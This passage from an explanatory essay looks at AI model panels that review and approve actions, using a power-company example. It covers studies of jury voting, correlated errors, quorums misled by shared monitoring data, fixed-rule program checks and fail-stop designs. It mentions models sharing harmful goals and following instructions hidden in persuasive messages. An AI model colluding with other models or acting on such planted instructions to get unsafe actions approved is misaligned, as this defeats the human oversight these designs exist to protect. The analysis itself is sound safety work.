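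Such a panel does not always outperform its best member. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed every individual judge. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), models chose among 12 candidate answers to reasoning problems, and in one comparison, relying on agreement between different models did 9.6 percentage points better than having a single model check the answers. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

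All of these figures concern wrong answers to test questions, so they don't show whether models from different developers would share harmful goals. Mixing suppliers could help a great deal if such goals came from one company's mistake, but it would help very little if they came from training methods that the whole industry uses. The proposal acknowledges that models with the same flawed objective could consistently agree on a bad decision, and it recommends consensus as a supplement to alignment work.

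Different models can also be misled by the same evidence. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, count how many separate faults it would take to mislead enough reviewers to get an action approved. If an action needs three approvals out of five and three reviewers rely on the same out-of-date monitoring data, one fault is enough. Adding reviewers doesn't help if the action still needs only three approvals, because the original three can provide them. Separate sources of evidence can help. The power company could give one model the line's temperature readings, another its electrical current and a third the images from an inspection camera. He and Yu support their argument with proofs and simulations, and have published a set of 120 tasks for testing it on real models.

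Checks that do not use AI are more likely to fail independently of the models, because a simple program cannot misread a persuasive message or follow instructions hidden in it. Suppose the models wrongly approve 15 actions in 10,000, and a program that enforces fixed safety rules catches 90% of wrong actions. If the program is no more likely to miss the ones the models approve, only 1.5 wrong actions in 10,000 get through. But someone has to write the rules in advance, which is easier for a limit on voltage than for the quality of a maintenance plan. The person who writes them may also share the misconception behind the models' errors, as Knight and Leveson's programmers shared misconceptions with each other.

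A designer can also make a system stop when its components disagree, instead of taking a majority vote. Knight and Leveson mention that Swedish State Railways controlled signals around Gothenburg with two separately written programs, and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. This works on a railway because stopping the trains is usually safe. The power company has no similarly safe option, since cutting off a line can be as dangerous as leaving it connected. Even on the railway, the signals would not turn red if both programs made the same mistake.
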